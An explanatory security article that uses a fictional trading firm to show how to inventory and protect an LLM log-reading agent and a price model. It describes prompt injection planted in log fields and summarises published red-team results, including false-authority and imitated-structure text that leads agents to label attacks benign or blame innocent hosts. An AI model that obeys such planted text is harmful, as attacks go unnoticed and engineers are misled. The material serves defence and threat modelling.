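# Securing the AI an organisation already runs: language models that read logs and machine-learning models that trade

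## What changes when an organisation runs AI inside its own systems

Many organisations now run machine-learning models inside the systems they depend on, alongside their existing databases and web servers. Some are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text. They take text as input and produce text, including commands to other software. Others are classical machine-learning models (linear models, decision trees and small neural networks), which engineers fit to numerical data for one task. A security team that already looks after servers and passwords must also look after these models, which can fail in ways that servers do not.

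The usual starting point is the attack surface, which the glossary of the US standards agency NIST defines as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, or two programs on one machine. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, warns that data crossing a trust boundary may be untrustworthy, so the receiving side has to check or block it. The guide also lists machine-learning models and their training data among the assets that need protection, alongside credit card data and medical images.

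People use the phrase "AI security" for several different jobs. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile (December 2025) separates three: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. These areas overlap. An LLM that reads security logs belongs to the first two, because it is a defensive tool that itself needs defending. An organisation faces the third problem even if it runs no AI, such as when an intruder sends an AI agent to look for weak servers.

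### An invented trading firm

Larkfield is a fictional small trading firm. Clients log in to its web portal, and its servers send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers records and raises security alerts. When an alert fires, an LLM reads the records that triggered it and writes a summary for the engineer on call. It can also run a short list of repair commands: restart a service, return a program to an earlier version, or change a firewall rule. An LLM that can call tools like these, as well as write, is commonly called an agent.

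On the trading side, a price model (also called an alpha model) forecasts how a handful of shares will move over the next few seconds, and a separate program turns the forecasts into orders. The price model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, sit in a database table. A job refits them every night, and the model loads them every morning. An attacker who can write to the log store or the parameter table could do more than Larkfield's staff suggest when they describe the first as an archive and the second as configuration.

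### From an event to a command

Systems record telemetry about themselves. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sort it into logs, metrics and traces. Logs are text records of single events, metrics are measurements over time, such as processor load, and traces follow one request through several services. A logging pipeline collects and stores this telemetry, makes it searchable and interprets it.

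When somebody mistypes a password on Larkfield's portal, the server writes a log message recording that a login failed for a certain user name from a certain address. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on LLMs in IT operations, describe a log message as a constant template with variable parameters. In this message, a developer wrote the template and the person trying to log in supplied the user name. The user name is therefore an untrusted field, meaning that an outsider can choose its content.

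Such fields are common. Examples in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) include a request's web address and body, the browser's description of itself (the user agent), domain-name queries and attempted user names. Object names in cloud storage are another example, since whoever writes or requests an object picks its name (*Agentic Cloud Decoys*, 2026). An outsider needs no account to put text in any of these fields. Even a refused request leaves a record, and SecurityWeek reported a demonstration in which an agent carried out instructions from the log of a blocked request (*‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, 2026).

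The record then goes to the SIEM, which stores it and applies rules. In Pasquini and colleagues' example, a typical rule raises an alert when a web server returns too many "page not found" errors within a set time. The wording of the untrusted fields does not affect this count.

It starts to make a difference at the next stage, when software pulls a batch of records from the SIEM, adds them to the LLM's input with the developer's instructions, and prompts it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. This has practical advantages over using earlier models, which, Zhang and colleagues explain, needed engineers to extract features from the logs, handled one task each, and lost accuracy when the software they monitored changed even slightly. An LLM can often interpret an unfamiliar log format without that preparation, and the same model can identify both the cause of a fault and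 the component at fault.

An LLM breaks its whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then repeatedly predicts the token most likely to come next and appends it. It processes the developer's instructions and the stranger's user name in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Database software can separate the two with a parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the command beforehand and the database engine treats whatever the user types only as a value. Programmers can therefore remove the underlying cause of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

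David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that an LLM will later read, so that the model follows it or draws the wrong conclusion. Developers can mark the data as data, and can train models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C regards these measures as overlays on a technology that does not itself distinguish data from instructions. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate the problem as programmers eliminated SQL injection, though this is a judgement about current designs and he offers no proof. The size of the risk varies. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text on one older, small model and saw success rates from zero to 96 per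 cent.

The model outputs a summary or a command. Pasquini and colleagues divide an operations agent's work into activation, usually by an alert; analysis, in which the agent queries the telemetry over several rounds; and the submission of a solution. A person may then carry out the repair, or another agent may do so through a command shell. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) mentions both tools that suggest scripts and tools that apply fixes automatically. A human approver is a safeguard only if he or she checks something besides the summary, because the summary is drawn from the same records that the attacker wrote to.

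### From market data to an order

A price model takes in numbers, so an attacker needs a different method. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, studied machine learning in trading algorithms in 2023 and found that several firms it supervises were using it on a large scale. Their models predicted the price of a particular instrument, mainly from the order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell with their prices and sizes. The models did not use fundamentals such as a company's earnings. The AFM cautioned that its findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general, but the sequence it describes is simple enough to use for Larkfield.

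The exchange sends out each change to the order book, and Larkfield's software condenses the book into features, numbers that each capture some aspect of it. The AFM mentions price trends and the ratio of purchases to sales, and notes that the data from the latest second or microsecond have the greatest predictive value. Suppose Larkfield uses just two features. One is the order imbalance: the number of shares that traders offer to buy minus the number they offer to sell, divided by the total. With 600 shares on the buying side and 400 on the selling side, the imbalance is (600 − 400) / 1,000, or 0.2. The other feature is the latest price change, say 0.4 cents. A linear model multiplies each feature by a stored weight and adds the results:

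forecast = 2 × imbalance + 0.5 × latest change = 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 cents

The weights 2 and 0.5 are the model's parameters. A neural network has many more parameters and combines them in ways that are harder to read, but it still turns a row of numbers into a forecast.

According to the AFM, the firm continuously updates the predicted price, and the prediction then activates the trading algorithm. Larkfield's order logic buys when the forecast rises above 0.5 cents and sells when it falls below −0.5 cents, so here it buys. A pre-trade limit, an automatic check independent of the price model, blocks any order beyond a set size, price or loss. An order that passes goes to the exchange. If it does not trade at once, it joins the order book and becomes part of the next input for every firm, including Larkfield.

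This model accepts only numbers and returns only a number, so an attacker can't use text to make it run a command, but they can still change the number it returns. Someone with access to the parameter table could change the weight from 2 to −4, which would turn the forecast into −0.6 and cause Larkfield to sell. A rival trader could produce the same forecast without access to Larkfield's systems by adding offers to sell 1,000 more shares, which would take the imbalance to −0.4.

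### What the models change

Before Larkfield adopted the LLM, a forged log entry was mainly a problem for investigators. Security teams have long known of log injection, in which an attacker forges entries or cuts them short to hide an intrusion. Once an agent reads the logs, a forged entry can also influence a repair during the incident. Pasquini and colleagues observe that earlier research on such agents assumed telemetry could be trusted. They add that strict checks on log format do not stop their attack, because the attacker's text can follow the format.

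*Agentic Cloud Decoys* makes the opposite assumption, that adversaries write part of the telemetry word for word, and recommends it as standard for systems of this kind. The paper is about decoys, fake cloud resources that defenders set up to attract intruders. Decoys increase the amount of attacker-written text a model has to read, but the assumption seems right even without them for any log that records outside traffic. Traders have always known that rivals write the order book, but with a price model, Larkfield's orders follow from the book with no person in between.

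Attackers could use logged text to trigger actions before LLMs read logs. Log4j is a free logging library for Java, built into thousands of software packages. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the project's volunteers accepted a feature in July 2013 that let the library look up information elsewhere while it processed a log message. An attacker who got a suitable string into a message could make the server fetch code and run it. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, known as Log4Shell, in November 2021. It became public on 9 December and received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. The maintainers could fix Log4j by restricting the lookups, because a logging library can do its job without them. Larkfield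 can't fix its LLM in the same way, because it installed the LLM to interpret the text.

Models also give attackers a reason to tamper with stored numbers. In ordinary software, the rule for when to buy would be in source code, where colleagues review changes and a version history records them. At Larkfield, much of that rule consists of two numbers in a table that a job overwrites every night. If someone changed a 2 to a −4, nothing would crash, and an engineer who glanced at the table might take the new value for the result of a normal refit. In Microsoft's scheme of threats, this is tampering, the unauthorised modification of data. The LLM also has parameters, often billions of them in files from an outside provider. Its behaviour depends too on the standing instructions that Larkfield's developers wrote, so anyone who can edit those instructions can change what it does without using prompt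 injection.

The agent's permissions raise a problem that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, the compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could update usage statistics there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

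Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must then give the compiler a right to that file that the user already holds.

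An LLM with repair commands is in much the same position as the compiler. Larkfield gave it the right to restart services and change firewall rules, but part of the text that determines which command it issues comes from people without that right. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that the problem can be fixed as completely in them as in ordinary software. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If Larkfield applied the rule strictly, the agent would lose its repair commands whenever an alert contained a stranger's user name or web request. Many of the alerts the firm wanted an agent to handle contain such text, and this conflict is much of what makes the agent hard to secure.

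The price model is a more limited deputy. It commits Larkfield's money in response to other people's orders, but it can only raise or lower a forecast. In 2023 the AFM similarly found that the algorithms it encountered could take few actions. Firms might not keep their models this limited. In April 2026 the AFM warned that self-learning models pose the greatest challenge to traditional oversight, particularly when firms give them more autonomy.

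### What stays the same

Most of what a security team did before the organisation adopted AI still applies, and some attacks on AI systems need no AI technique. An intruder with a stolen database password can rewrite Larkfield's weights with an ordinary update command. An intruder who takes over the server that runs the agent can issue the repair commands directly, without misleading the LLM.

Software flaws also last a long time. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the vulnerability in the Log4j library "endemic" and expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. The organisations that coped best knew where they used the library and had the staff and procedures to act on that knowledge, but few could do so at the speed required. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted,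 though it had no authoritative source of figures.

Attackers' use of AI has so far made these familiar weaknesses more pressing. *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* (Vakulov, 2026) describes autonomous agents that shorten the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation, chain weaknesses together and steal credentials. This gives a firm like Larkfield reason to patch faster and guard passwords better, whether or not it runs any models.

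Those measures protect against some of the new exposures much better than others. An attacker needs a foothold inside the firm, or an insider's access, to change the weights, so narrow write permissions and a reliable record of changes help protect the parameter table as they would any valuable data. The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's study, by contrast, has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to alter a log once the defender has stored it. That attacker only needs to send traffic to a public server. Similarly, an attacker only needs an account with a broker to place an order that Larkfield's price model will read.

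## Listing the AI components and tracing who can write to their inputs

To protect its organisation's AI components, a security team needs to know what they are and who can put data into them. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey cited by Cisco, only 37 per cent of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment.

### Finding the components

Larkfield built its log-reading agent and its price model itself, so the team can list both from memory. Features that suppliers have added to products the firm already uses are harder to spot. Google's cloud service, for example, has a feature called "Explain this log entry". In *Read Between The Logs*, Matan (2025) showed that it passed log records, including the browser description from a stranger's web request, to Google's Gemini model in an automatic prompt. A firm whose engineers use this feature has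 an LLM reading its logs, even if nobody there decided to deploy one.

The team should look for AI features in the release notes and administrator settings of each product it has purchased. It can't assume that the supplier will deal with any weakness. When a researcher at the security company LevelBlue reported that text planted in Windows event logs could mislead an AI summary, Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

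Staff also adopt AI tools without approval, which is often called shadow AI. An analyst might paste log records into a personal chatbot account, or a developer might connect a coding agent to the service that collects the firm's software errors. The coding agent then reads logs, though few people would think of it as a security tool. Ghostjacking, the attack through the log of a blocked request, targets such agents. SC Media reported that researchers from the company Tenet presented the attack at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in summer 2026, using agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

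Such tools leave traces in network records (connections to AI providers), expense claims for subscriptions, lists of browser extensions, and code that contains an AI provider's access key. None of these will reveal a chatbot on somebody's own phone, so the team also has to ask staff, who will answer more honestly if they don't expect to be punished.

Defenders can use attackers' methods for finding models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, lists file formats that an attacker might look for, such as ONNX, HDF5, Pickle and PyTorch. Larkfield can search its own servers for these files, but the search would miss the price model because its parameters are two numbers in a database table. To find a model like that, someone has to read the scheduled jobs or ask each department which of its decisions depend on numbers that a program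 has fitted to data.

### What to record

The team then fills in the same record for every component. These are the entries for Larkfield's two systems.

| | Log-reading agent | Price model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert, the log records behind it, the results of the agent's own searches, the developers' standing instructions | The live order book, the latest price change, the stored weights, the price history for the nightly refit |
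| Who can write to them | Anyone who can send traffic to the portal; staff with write access to the log store; developers who edit the instructions | Anyone who can place an order on the exchange; the data supplier; staff and programs with write access to the weights or the history |
| What the output triggers | A summary for the engineer on call; a restart, a return to an earlier version or a firewall change | An order to buy or sell, if it passes the pre-trade limit |
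| Credentials | An account that searches the SIEM; an account that runs the repair commands | A database account that reads the weights; the order program's exchange login |
| Stored files | The LLM's parameter files, the instructions, the list of permitted tools | The table of weights, the code that computes the features, the price history |
| Owner | Head of operations | Head of trading research |

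The entry for credentials should record where each one is stored. MITRE warns that agents' configuration files often contain keys and passwords, because this is more convenient than using a proper vault, and that anyone who can read the file can use those keys without going through the agent. The entry should also list the permissions the agent's account actually has. If the account can delete firewall rules, the entry should include that permission, even if the developers only meant the agent to add rules.

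*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks on LLM systems and defences against them. Some of the design choices it identifies would make useful extra rows, including where the training data came from, whether the system shares its infrastructure with others, which software libraries it depends on, and whether the model keeps learning after deployment. Larkfield's price model does, because the nightly job fits it to new market data.

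A common mistake is to list the models without their inputs. An inventory that gives only the LLM's name, version and supplier doesn't show that a visitor to the portal can write to its input. Another mistake is to give a system as the source of an input. Writing only "Input: SIEM" makes the input look safe because Larkfield owns the SIEM, so the record also has to name the people whose words the SIEM stores. Teams also tend to leave out anything they regard as configuration, such as the table of weights. They tend to treat the inventory as finished, although it goes out of date whenever somebody connects a new log source, gives the agent another tool or changes data supplier.

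Each component's owner should be a named person with the authority to switch it off. The job titles in the table stand for named people. For a feature inside a purchased product, the owner should still be someone at Larkfield, whatever the supplier has promised in the contract.

### Which log fields an outsider writes

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* divides the fields of a cloud log into those the provider derives and those the client supplies. The same division works for Larkfield's portal.

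| Field | Who chooses the content | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested web address | The visitor | The server's maximum length; browsers encode spaces and some symbols |
| Browser description (user agent) | The visitor | The server's maximum length |
| Attempted username | The visitor | Any length limit that the server enforces |
| DNS name (the site name that a computer looks up) | Whoever made up the name | 63 characters between dots, about 253 in all |
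| Source address | The visitor's network | Numbers in a fixed format |
| Time and result of the request | Larkfield's server | Fixed formats |

An outsider can get a DNS name of their choice into the logs without visiting the portal. They can email an employee a link containing the name, and if the employee clicks it, the employee's computer looks the name up.

A visitor can't write a sentence in the source address, but many SIEMs enrich their records by looking up further information and adding it. One common lookup turns a numerical address into a name, and whoever controls that block of addresses can choose the name. A field that the team has marked as safe may therefore lead the SIEM to add text written by an outsider.

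These fields are often the best evidence of an attack, so Larkfield can't solve the problem by deleting them. A more practical aim is to keep their text away from decisions that don't need it. The prototype in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* groups events into sessions using only the fields that the provider derives, so an attacker's wording can't determine which events the agent examines together.

How long Larkfield keeps its logs also matters. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, point out that planted text stays in storage and takes effect when an analyst later queries the LLM. If the agent can search a year of logs, everyone who sent a request to the portal that year can write to its input.

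### Following a field as far as the model

The table shows what an outsider can put into a log, but several programs handle the record before the LLM reads it. Suppose a visitor sends a browser description of 2,000 characters. Larkfield's web server logs all of it. The SIEM's parser, which splits each record into named fields, keeps the first 1,024 characters, and the program that assembles the LLM's input keeps the first 200 characters of each field. That leaves the visitor room for about 30 words, which is enough for an instruction but not for a long false story.

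Parsers can also let more through than the team expects. Some store a record as a single block of text if it doesn't match the expected format. A 200-character limit on the browser description would not apply to that block, so an attacker might break the format on purpose. The agent may also be able to search an unparsed copy of the logs.

Encoding text does not necessarily make it safe. In a web address, each space may turn into "%20", which stops some simple programs from recognising a phrase. An LLM can often read the encoded phrase anyway, and another program may decode it before the LLM receives it. The team therefore has to check the exact text that the LLM receives. It can do this by sending a harmless marker string through each field and searching for it in the LLM's input.

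*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's Salesforce poster at DEF CON 34, sets out to measure how much these steps matter in a real system. The study catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tests whether text planted in each field reaches the agents built on the SIEM and steers them. It considers four possible results: the agent suppresses a real detection, investigates a decoy, can't complete its analysis, or calls a tool on the attacker's behalf. It also compares defences that work with those that only appear to. The abstract contains no figures, and the findings do not seem to be public as of December 2026. Larkfield can copy the method, but it would need its own numbers even if the findings were public, because its parser and length limits are its own.

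### Who can move the price model's inputs

For the price model, the team should consider outsiders, the data supplier and employees separately, because each can reach different inputs. An intruder who has stolen an employee's password counts as an employee here.

| Input | Outsider | Data supplier | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live order book | Can place and cancel orders | Can delay, drop or garble updates | Can change the software that reads the feed |
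| Latest price change | Can trade at a different price | Can report a wrong price | Can change the software that reads the feed |
| Price history | Can affect it only by trading | Can send wrong records or corrections | Can edit the stored data |
| Stored weights | Can affect them only through the history | Can affect them only through the history | Can edit the table, given write access |

Many of the supplier's errors will be accidents. If a company splits each of its shares into two and the supplier fails to record the split, the share price appears to halve overnight in the historical data. The nightly job might then fit the weights to a crash that never happened. An attacker who had broken into the supplier could introduce the same error deliberately, and Larkfield would see the same symptoms.

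*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), helps to check this table for gaps. It lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model might have. Three directly match Larkfield's inputs: control of the training data (the price history), the model (the weights) and the data that the deployed model reads (the live order book). A fourth is control of the source code, including third-party libraries, so the table also needs an entry for the code that computes the order imbalance.

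The other two capabilities fit less neatly. One concerns labels, the right answers that a model learns from. For a price model, the label is the price a few seconds later. A rival can change it only by trading, but a supplier can change it by editing a file. The other capability is query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the model's predictions. No outsider can query Larkfield's model directly, but a rival can get a noisy form of query access by placing orders and watching how the market responds.

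Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know, and mention finance as a field where it matters whether an attacker knows the model's features. A rival who knows that Larkfield uses the order imbalance knows which side of the book to fill. So the inventory should record who can read the feature code as well as who can change it.

### What the threat catalogues are good for

Once the records are complete, the team can check them against published catalogues of attacks to find what it has overlooked. No single catalogue covers both of Larkfield's systems well.

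ATLAS is the best of them for working out how an attack might unfold. Its July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage from reconnaissance to impact, and specific techniques for achieving them. Each technique has a maturity label (feasible, demonstrated or realized), so a team can separate emerging threats from established ones. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and that several large banks contributed to the latest phase of work, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

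The ATLAS entry closest to Larkfield's log problem covers malicious prompts that arrive through a public-facing application and remain there until an AI system reads them. Its examples are email, shared documents and ticketing systems. A login page fits the definition, but the entry does not contain the word "log". For the price model, ATLAS counts access to the environment where a model's data originate as one form of access to the model. An exchange fits that description if it is read broadly.

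OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two lists of ten risks that work better as design checklists than as rankings. OWASP (2026) checked its latest ranking for LLM applications against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that experts put prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may be right, but the count alone can't confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection.

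The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. In a comment published with OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. This is a reason for Larkfield's team to complete the rows on triggers and credentials first if it is short of time.

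OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which starts with the hijacking of an agent's goal. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, sets out the other entries, which include unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The last of these applies to an engineer who approves a repair after reading only the agent's summary. Neither OWASP list was written for a model that takes in numbers and returns a forecast, although the LLM list covers data and model poisoning in applications built on language models.

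The NIST taxonomy is the most useful for the price model because it treats predictive AI separately from generative AI. Larkfield's team can use it to work out what someone who controls the weights could do, but it deliberately leaves ordinary attacks on the underlying platform to other taxonomies. For the stolen database password that gave the attacker that control, the team needs a general catalogue such as MITRE's ATT&CK. ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the additions in October. For dishonest employees, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) maintains a collection of techniques that insiders have used.

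NIST's categories also fit markets imperfectly. NIST describes an attacker on a deployed model as adding small changes to the data that the model reads. On an exchange, each such change is an order that somebody else may accept, so the attacker risks money with every attempt. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give a false picture of supply or demand, and compliance departments were watching for it long before firms used machine learning. Larkfield's security team should fill in the outsider column together with the compliance staff, who probably know more about it.

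## How log entries written by outsiders mislead the model that reads them

An outsider who can write to a log can affect what an LLM concludes from it, even if the LLM can only write text. The model may label an attack harmless, so that nobody looks at it, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts. It may also lead an engineer to investigate something that never happened. An agent that can run repair commands can do further damage, which the next section covers.

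### One request, from the attacker to the engineer's screen

Suppose an attacker sends Larkfield's portal a web request that tries to read the client database through SQL injection. The request's browser description starts normally but ends with a claim that Larkfield's security team has approved this traffic. The portal refuses the request and logs it. After a burst of similar requests, a SIEM rule raises an alert, and a program passes the 20 log records that triggered it to the LLM. The on-call engineer, woken at three in the morning, reads the LLM's short summary, which describes an approved security test, and doesn't investigate.

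The rule worked, and the log accurately records what the attacker sent. Only the summary is wrong. The engineer could find the error by opening the original records, but Larkfield installed the LLM so that engineers would not have to open them all.

Researchers at the security company Tenable used almost the same attack on Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, the assistant behind the "Explain this log entry" feature. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* explains that they planted text in the browser description of a web request. When a user later asked the assistant about the logs, its answer could include a link to a phishing page. Even a general question about recent activity could lead Gemini to the planted entry. The interface showed the full entry only to users who clicked for more details. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks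 Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that the attacker needed no account and that seven Google Cloud services would log a suitable request from an outsider.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. The assistant's log summaries now show web addresses as plain text, so users can no longer click on them. This removes the attacker's easiest way to exploit a summary. Planted text can still reach Gemini, however, and an attacker could use it to keep an attack out of the summary without needing a link.

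LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates how text planted in logs can create false leads. A researcher planted text in the logs of a web server, a remote-login service and a Windows machine. The model's summaries of all three gave a false source address, and none mentioned that the address had been changed. In the Windows case, the researcher entered the text in the user name and domain fields during a failed login attempt. The summary blamed an unrelated payroll workstation and recommended investigating the false address. An attacker could use this to keep analysts busy while breaking in somewhere else.

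The researcher had expected the user name field to be too short for this, because online documentation gave a limit of 20 characters. But Windows logged 120 characters in each field. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the researcher contacted Microsoft in case it had overlooked the missing limit. Microsoft decided not to fix the issue immediately, based on its "bug bar", the published criteria it uses to rank security flaws. The decision is understandable, since Windows had correctly recorded what somebody typed, and the error came from a simple chatbot running on an unnamed model. But it leaves Larkfield to set its own limit on how much of those fields its LLM receives.

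### How often each kind of planted text works

A demonstration needs only one success, so it shows little about how often an attack would work. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often attacks worked in 48 conditions, which combined four kinds of planted text, three tasks and four levels of defence. In each condition, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, processed 200 artificial log records one at a time. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, and had planted text at the end of one field that an outsider controls. The other 80 were harmless, and would reveal any defence that labelled every record an attack.

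Plain overrides, which tell the model to disregard its instructions, never made it label an attack benign. Text made to look encoded failed on every task. False authority, in which the text claims to come from someone such as a security administrator, led the model to label 68 per cent of the attacks benign when there were no defences. Imitated structure mimics the end of the log and then supplies a finished verdict. It changed only 17 per cent of the labels but succeeded on 96 per cent of the summaries.

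The model labelled none of the attacks benign when they carried a plain override, which suggests that it could recognise them. The 68 per cent therefore seems unlikely to include attacks that the model would have missed anyway, although Pandey and Bhujang report no run without planted text to confirm this.

The lightest defence puts each field inside tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second adds a filter that replaces suspicious phrases. The third uses the tags without the filter and restricts the model's output to one of a few prepared answers. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for the two kinds of text that worked.

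| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Recommended response, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommended response, imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

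Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with fixed answers, the strongest defence by this measure. These averages include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an informed attacker would not use. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from 50.5 to 23.5 per cent. Differences of less than about nine percentage points in the table may be due to chance.

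The logs were synthetic, with field names and attack types borrowed from two public research datasets. Real logs contain truncated and reformatted text, which could make the attacks easier or harder. The results also depend on the age of the model. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on the results of earlier studies, and it predicted that plain overrides would get 92 per cent of attacks labelled benign. On the real model, plain overrides never worked. Such findings can therefore go out of date quickly, and Pandey and Bhujang's own may have done so too.

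### Why summaries fare worst

Labelling a record means choosing from a few words, but summarising it means deciding which facts matter, which to leave out and how confident to sound. Planted text can influence each of these decisions. In an example from Pandey and Bhujang, a record contained an obvious SQL injection attempt, followed by text that imitated the end of the log and a verdict. GPT-4o mini described the record as routine application traffic.

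Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An attack on a label counted as a success only if the label was "benign". An attack on a summary counted as a success if the summary accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or called the activity harmless when the record showed otherwise. Counting all three is reasonable, since any of them could mislead an engineer, but it gives the attacker more ways to succeed.

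It also makes successful attacks hard to detect automatically. In the condition where attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time, Pandey and Bhujang found no explicit benign labels in the summaries. If Larkfield searched for the word "benign" to catch misleading summaries, it would miss nearly all of them. Recommended responses were harder to corrupt, with success rates of at most 39 per cent, but each success produced a recommendation to take no action against a real attack.

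### When a fixed answer format helps

Forcing the answer into a fixed form, which should leave an attacker less to influence, had mixed results. When the model wrote summaries, attacks that imitated structure succeeded 38 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent with tags alone. When it labelled records that contained false authority, attacks succeeded more often with fixed answers than with tags alone, 33 per cent of the time against 15. That difference, about 40 records out of 120 against 18, is larger than chance would normally produce.

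Pandey and Bhujang argue that the constraint can't undo the false claim's influence because the model reads the claim and weighs the evidence before the constraint applies. With only a few labels to choose from, the model then labels more of the doubtful cases as benign. The first part of this explanation follows from the design, but the second is an interpretation that they did not test separately.

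*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia in 2026, seems to contradict their result. Nakajima tested agents that investigate computers after a suspected break-in. The attacker already controls a Windows computer and creates a scheduled task with planted text in its settings. The agent collects the list of tasks as JSON, a text format that uses brackets and quotation marks to separate values. The planted text contains closing brackets, so the text after them appears to be outside the collected data. That text is an order, supposedly from an administrator, to report that there is no threat.

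Nakajima also showed that the same method could make an agent accuse a legitimate Microsoft update task and invent reasons for the accusation. The measurements cover only the version that hides a threat. Four models each faced it 50 times under four different prompts, from a formal request for JSON to a casual question. These are the attacker's success rates in per cent:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
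|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Concise evaluation | 10 | 44 | 34 | 100 |
| Brief review | 34 | 72 | 96 | 100 |
| Casual question | 0 | 88 | 74 | 98 |

The strict JSON prompt cut the attacks' success rate to between 0 and 12 per cent, which Nakajima credits to its fixed format and objectives. But unlike the casual prompt, it also set out the investigation in steps and included a sample answer. The sample already marked the computer as suspicious and named a file called update.exe, which was also the name of the program that the attacker's scheduled task ran. A model that merely copied the sample would therefore have appeared to resist the attack. All 800 trials were attacks, so they can't show whether a model given the strict prompt would also have raised an alarm about a clean computer.

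The planted text was also badly suited to the strict prompt, because it asked for a particular sentence that did not fit the required format. An attacker who guessed the format could ask for a valid JSON answer instead. This worked in a small test by a security practitioner, Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, in which every model had to return its verdict as JSON. A security model with eight billion parameters rated all eight events with planted text as merely informational, and in one case it copied word for word a complete answer that the attacker had supplied.

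These results fit together if the content of the required answer matters more than its format. In the strict prompt, Nakajima told the models beforehand to look for signs of an attack and to list reasons, file names and tasks. Pandey and Bhujang's constraint came afterwards and required no evidence. Requiring JSON is not enough by itself. Nakajima's approach probably helps, although the sample answer makes it impossible to say how much.

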